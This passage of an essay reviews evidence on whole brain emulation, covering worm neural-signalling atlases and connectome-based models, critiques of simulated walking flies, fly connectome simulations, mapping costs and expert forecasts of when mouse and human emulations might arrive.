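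Progress in recording was more important. Dalrymple listed several recent papers in which laboratories had filmed activity across most of the worm's nervous system. He had not yet found one in which they also stimulated chosen cells, the step Nemaload had been designed around. Laboratories published such experiments only later. The title of niconiconi's post was inaccurate because there had been progress, though there was still no working emulation.

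The same distinction applies to forecasts about people. Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is for a generic human brain, built from many people's data and without any one person's memories. A forecast for uploading a particular person should be later.

### Byrnes's eight examples

In November 2023 Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, gave a more general reason for pessimism in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He argued against the central hypothesis of brain emulation, that builders can copy a brain without understanding it. He was responding to *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue published the day before about a plan by Dalrymple for uploading humans.

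Byrnes contrasted two kinds of program. One would be a vast, unreadable list of neurons with their measured properties and connections. The other would look like ordinary machine-learning code, with learning algorithms that people understood, and would load a particular person's memories and desires from a scan. He thought the readable program was possible in principle but doubted that anyone could make the list work. Both would begin with a human connectome, so he favoured making one either way.

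Most of the eight examples are of small biological details that a modeller could easily leave out. During suckling, for instance, a group of neurons in the hypothalamus releases the hormone oxytocin in synchronized pulses every few minutes. A program that produces such pulses is easy to write, but explaining them from the properties of the cells took decades, even though the researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce. Their eventual model had to include chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. In another example, an animal learns to avoid a taste if it feels sick some hours later. Novel tastes start two chemical processes, lasting about three and eight hours, in certain neurons, so an experimenter who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the past few seconds would get data that made no sense.

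Byrnes concludes from this that until a model reproduces the right behaviour, its builders can't tell which missing detail is causing the failure or whether they have measured the right things, and that people who understand what a circuit is for can judge which details they can safely leave out.

The worm is one of the eight examples, but Byrnes gives it only a few lines and admits to being unfamiliar with the details. A group of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic stomach movements in lobsters and crabs is better evidence. A commenter in 2011 had proposed it as a cleaner test than the worm because its inputs and outputs are simpler. According to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes but had not checked, decades of recording and modelling have not fully explained how the circuit works, even with a complete wiring map. Researchers can put electrodes into these cells and have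 studied them for a long time, so neglect is a much weaker excuse here. However, the emulators wanted to copy a nervous system, which is less demanding than explaining how one works.

If Byrnes is right, the difficulty is mainly with cells, and we should expect slow progress on the worm. That progress would still not be a good guide to when human brains will be emulated. When a reader took the worm example to mean that human emulation was far off, Byrnes replied that the inference was "less of a slam dunk" than it seemed, because Dalrymple knew the worm's problems first-hand and was still hopeful about emulating people.

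The longest reply came from a member of a "Lo-Fi Uploading" group at a 2023 workshop, probably Jacob Cannell, whom Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* lists alongside gwern and a funder named Miron. The commenter agreed that building a brain up from its cells was far too complex, and proposed copying its behavior instead. Researchers would surround a mouse with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. This is a form of distillation, in which one system learns to imitate another from its inputs and outputs. Researchers would also train a second network to predict the settings of the first from a brain scan.

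This might produce a very convincing mouse, but it would defeat much of the purpose of emulation. Many different networks can fit the same recorded behaviour, just as many sets of weights could have made the Hiroshima worm turn around, and they may behave differently in situations that weren't recorded. A memory that never affected the mouse's behaviour during filming would leave no trace in the training data. The second network might recover it from the scan, but only if it had learned to recognise such memories from other mice, which again raises the question of what to measure. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the first network is a simulation, which would be enough for some purposes but would be little evidence about whether emulation works.

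### AI that doesn't copy brains

In 2011, a forecast of when brains would be emulated could also serve as a forecast for AI, but developers have since built very capable AI without copying a brain. Schons notes that a language model's architecture is quite different from a brain's, and training one didn't require measuring any synapses. The failure to emulate a worm is therefore no evidence that such systems will stop improving or that human-level AI is far away.

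It does matter to people who hoped that emulations would arrive first and make AI safer, for instance by letting many fast copies of a trustworthy person work on the problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) puts emulation decades away unless advanced AI speeds it up, and finds essentially no overlap between the forecasts for emulation and for advanced AI. That estimate assumes funding stays modest. Even with superintelligent help, the memo estimates that a human emulation would take about a year or more, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and someone still has to slice, stain and scan a brain.

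## Worm and fly experiments from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Dalrymple was still looking for an experiment in which a laboratory switches on chosen worm neurons and films the others. Randi, Sharma and colleagues, in Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, published one in 2023. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports tests of 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons in the worm's head, which is 66% of the pairs in the head and about a quarter of those in the whole animal. The researchers carried out much of what Nemaload had planned, though they picked their targets mostly at random instead of using a model to choose them.

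### Switching on one neuron at a time

The group bred worms whose neurons all carried the proteins needed for optogenetics and calcium imaging, and coloured markers that identified each neuron. They held each worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron for a third or half of a second, and filmed the rest of the head for 30 seconds before moving to the next neuron. A session lasted at most 40 minutes, which was too short to cover every neuron, so they pooled data from 113 worms. They tested some pairs of neurons once and others as many as 59 times.

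By a strict statistical standard, 1,310 of the pairs (about 6%) had a functional connection. Most of the rest passed neither the test for a connection nor the test for its absence. As expected, neurons joined by a synapse were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart. But in a large fraction of the directly wired pairs, activating the first neuron reliably had no effect on the second.

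To see how much the wiring map could predict, Randi and colleagues built a model from it. They set the synaptic weights from the number of synapses, guessed the signs from gene expression, and made the usual assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but across all pairs the model's R² was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response every time. They then fitted the weights and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections. The match improved but was still poor.

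Part of the mismatch came from extrasynaptic signalling, in which neurons communicate outside synapses. The group repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release the packets that hold neuropeptides. The mutants' responses matched the wiring map somewhat better than those of normal worms. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing synapses, but activating it in a normal worm strongly activated three types of neuron that the wiring model had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, about as fast as other functional connections. Neuroscientists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow background influences, but signals this fast meant that a modeller could no longer safely leave them out of a simulation of even a few seconds of activity.

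The atlas makes emulating the worm look more feasible, but it makes emulating a brain from a scan look harder. One laboratory made measurements that had been missing for decades, which supports Dalrymple's reply that hardly anyone had tried. But no electron microscope image of RID's synapses would have revealed what RID does. Anyone hoping to emulate a brain from a scan of a dead one would need to find such signals another way, perhaps from molecular labels. This may be a bigger problem in worms than in people. Randi and colleagues point out that neuropeptides spread by diffusion, which suits an animal a millimetre long, and that distance may weaken or slow them in a mammal's brain. However, mammals use neuropeptides too, and nobody has made the equivalent measurement in one.

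The atlas is also far from a full description of a worm. The altered animals crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal ones, so their signalling may have been unusual too. Responses to the same stimulus could vary in size and even in sign, and the atlas averages over this variation. Because a signal can pass through other neurons before reaching the one that responds, the atlas does not give the weights of individual synapses.

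### A model that used the wiring map successfully

Leifer's group then tried to infer those weights. Matthew Creamer and his colleagues describe the result in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a preprint of November 2024 that seems not to have appeared in a journal yet. They used a linear dynamical system, which in its simplest form is:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

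Here x(t) lists every neuron's activity at time t, u(t) is the laser stimulation, and B gives the stimulation's effect on the neuron it hits. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron j on neuron i one step later. Creamer's group set Aᵢⱼ to zero wherever the connectome has no synapse from j to i, and fitted the remaining entries to recordings from the atlas. "Linear" means that doubling a stimulus doubles the response, and two stimuli together produce the sum of their separate effects.

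Such a model can still predict responses between neurons with no synapse between them. Suppose j connects to k and k to i, but j does not connect directly to i. If Aₖⱼ is 0.5 and Aᵢₖ is −0.4, then raising j by one unit raises k by 0.5 one step later and lowers i by 0.2 the step after that. A network of 302 neurons has many such routes, and their effects can add up or cancel.

The group tested the model on worms whose data they had not used to fit it. Worms differ from one another, so even a perfect model of the average worm would make errors on a new one. The model predicted individual neurons' responses 92% as well as the reproducibility of those responses allows, which doesn't mean it captured 92% of what a worm's nervous system does. It could also predict the activity of neurons hidden from it from the activity of the others.

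The model did much worse when the group scrambled the connectome while keeping the number of connections the same. This is the most important control, because it rules out the possibility that any network with so many adjustable numbers would have fitted. Scrambling puts the connections in the wrong places. If the scrambled network has no short route from neuron j to neuron i, no choice of weights will produce a response in i that j causes in real worms, and its false routes will tend to produce responses that real worms don't have. Adding connections beyond those in the real connectome did not improve the model.

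That last result is hard to reconcile with the atlas, in which the same laboratory had found signals travelling outside the wiring. Leifer said in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer added that extrasynaptic signals could still be very important for particular connections, and that differences between animals might hide some of them. The fitted weights may also include some of the effects of extrasynaptic signalling. If j affects i partly through a synapse and partly through a neuropeptide, the fit gives a single number for both. The model would then predict correctly but misdescribe the cause, making it partly a simulation.

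The preprint came out within weeks of another study from the same laboratory that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, sorted the 188 head neurons into communities, first by how they are wired together and then by how they respond to one another. The wiring gave 20 communities and the responses gave six. The two groupings scored 0.105 for similarity, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Only the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, formed a matching community in both. The best-connected neurons in the two networks also differed, except for one pair, AVEL and AVER.

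These results are compatible because Dvali's group compared the wiring with the responses directly, whereas Creamer's model runs signals through the wiring for many steps before its output is compared with the responses. The communities in the direct connections don't have to resemble the communities in the combined effect of all the routes through those connections. So a connectome can largely determine the responses even if the two look different when compared directly.

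Creamer's result is the strongest evidence from worm research against Kaufman's pessimism. Once the data had been collected, a fairly simple model predicted how new animals would respond. But it did so for immobilised worms, mainly for neurons in the head, with one neuron stimulated at a time. The model is linear, so it has no thresholds and cannot learn, and it describes an average worm. Nobody appears to have tried the trained-worm test that Kaufman proposed in 2014 on this or any other model. The model's weights also came from stimulating neurons in living worms thousands of times, which nobody could do for the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

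Recent work on flies gives some reason for caution about scrambling tests. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the mushroom body, where flies form memories of smells. The real wiring did 0.09 better than a partly shuffled version under two ways of setting the neurons' unmeasured properties, and 0.09 worse under a third. When Liu set the mix of active cells to the proportion seen in recordings, the model with the real wiring failed to learn. Creamer's test is less exposed to this problem because recordings determined its weights, but it would be worth repeating with different assumptions about the neurons.

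### Why a walking fly proves little

Journalists and the public have paid more attention to simulated animals that move. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems publicised a simulated fly in which a model of the brain controlled the body, and company representatives spoke of "brain uploading". According to a scientist who reviewed a reply to the claim for the journal eLife, the company released no paper or code to accompany the claim.

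The reply was Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, who built a deliberately absurd animal with the brain of a worm and the body of a fly. It works like this:

1. The simulated body has 148 sensors that report the angles of the legs and body. Random connections pass these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
2. The signals spread through the worm's 302 neurons. The weights are fixed, with each one's size taken from the number of synapses and its sign from the chemical the neuron releases.
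3. A separate artificial neural network, the decoder, turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.

The researchers trained only the decoder. They used deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, and rewarded the decoder for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. The simulated fly walked very realistically.

The decoder had learned to produce walking, and the worm's wiring only had to supply it with varied enough signals. Because the leg angles fed back into the network, the worm neurons' activity rose and fell in time with the steps, and the decoder could turn that rhythm into movement. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have done equally well, but they didn't test one, an omission that two of eLife's three reviewers criticized in some form. Another reviewer objected that the worm's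 wiring may have contributed something, since worms also move rhythmically, and doubted that the method would work as easily for navigating by sight.

Even with those reservations, the sphinx shows why lifelike movement is poor evidence of emulation. A faithful model of a fly's brain should make a fly's body walk, but so can a trained decoder attached to the wrong animal's brain. A better test would be to silence a particular neuron in the model and check whether the walking changes as it does in a real fly with the same neuron silenced, because the decoder wasn't trained on the effects of silencing neurons.

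The sphinx's rule for setting weights came from BAAIWorm, a more serious model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. BAAIWorm joins a detailed model of worm neurons to a soft body in a simulated environment, and reproduces the zigzag path of a worm approaching a target. It is a better model than the Hiroshima group's or the Lego robot because it matches a worm's body to a worm's brain and also uses recordings of neural activity. But the zigzag alone is weak evidence, for the same reason that the sphinx's walk is. Neither BAAIWorm nor Eon's fly counts for much against the worm argument.

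### What the fly's wiring can predict

The better evidence from flies comes from a model that barely moves. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's whole brain, about 140,000 neurons, using almost nothing except its connectome. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains the method. The neurons fire at a threshold, as in the Lego robot, and all of them have the same threshold and timing. The weight of each connection is:

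wᵢⱼ = c × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

As before, nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses. The sign sⱼ is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant c is the same for the whole brain, and the modellers found it by trial and error. It was the only number they adjusted, whereas Creamer's group adjusted thousands.

When the modellers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding. Schons reports that the firing rates matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model also reproduced a grooming response. Nobody had trained the model to feed, so this was a real prediction from wiring, though a narrow one. Most of the simulated brain was silent, and the model could not learn, fly or court a mate. The modellers set whether each neuron excites or inhibits others using predictions of which chemical it releases, and the review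 *Connectomes* points out that any mistakes in those predictions carry through to the simulated activity.

The fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, and its connectome is decades newer, yet very crude assumptions already gave useful predictions about its feeding response. Fly neurons mostly fire in spikes, which suits simple models, and the route from taste to feeding is presumably fairly direct. The fly result fits Hayworth's suspicion in 2011 that a larger nervous system might be easier to emulate than the worm's, and it weakens Kaufman's first premise, that the worm's is about the easiest to emulate.

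Later maps also cover wiring outside the brain. The connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons, includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain towards the muscles without guessing the connections. Another map, described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body and suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour.

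The male connectome became popular online in September 2026. People posted videos of a "fly brain" playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and the shooter Doom, and controlling a robot. Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, looked for the code behind them and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration acknowledged that the system had overtrained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of its visual input. Some other projects put a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx. Others adjusted the connectome's own weights until the system could do the task, so the result no longer depended on how a real fly's synapses work. A full loop from the senses through an intact connectome to movement was still a research problem.

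Small errors in the values that a connectome leaves out could also matter a great deal. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports tests on models of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Changing all the weights by 1% in the most damaging direction raised the typical error from 3 degrees to 21. Networks with shuffled wiring were just as sensitive, so this may be a weakness of trained models rather than of flies. Even so, two reconstructions can differ about as much as two individual flies do, which is a problem for uploading a particular fly.

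### Cheaper maps and the remaining measurements

The new fly maps exist partly because the cost per neuron has fallen more than a hundredfold since the first worm map, thanks to faster electron microscopes and AI that traces neurons through the images. People still have to correct the tracing, and in 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correction alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a mouse brain. Google's PATHFINDER, a later AI tool, rejects implausible joins between neuron fragments and cuts the human correction about 80-fold. Schons now estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

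Recording has improved too, but it is much further from what emulation needs. Microscopes can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, which is 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion per second, 700 times as many, and a human brain more than 17 trillion. A microscope can image dead tissue slowly, but it has to record a living brain's activity as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect wiring maps to stay ahead of recordings for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and using that to infer what they can't measure in larger ones.

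Researchers have proposed systematically stimulating and recording the worm's entire nervous system to find out how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording, in The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), argue that the time for this work has come and that the methods might later extend to fish, mice and even people. Laboratories already have a map of the worm's wiring, data on which genes are active in each of its cells and recordings of its neural activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that datasets combining structure and function from the same individual are extremely rare in any species. Such datasets would let modellers test directly whether a scan predicts a neuron's behaviour. If a scan did so in worms, researchers would still need to find out whether the same rules hold in mammals.

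Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues count perhaps 5,000 in all, even when they include related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

Schons gives the most specific dates. An accurate emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, most likely a larval zebrafish's, could arrive between about 2029 and 2034, given roughly $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, though it could cost ten times as much and take another ten years. The human emulation, forecast for the late 2040s, would cost tens of billions. Schons based these dates on trends and conversations with dozens of experts, and doubts that AI will bring them much closer, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Schons gives no separate date for the worm,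 and the human forecast does not depend on emulating the worm first.
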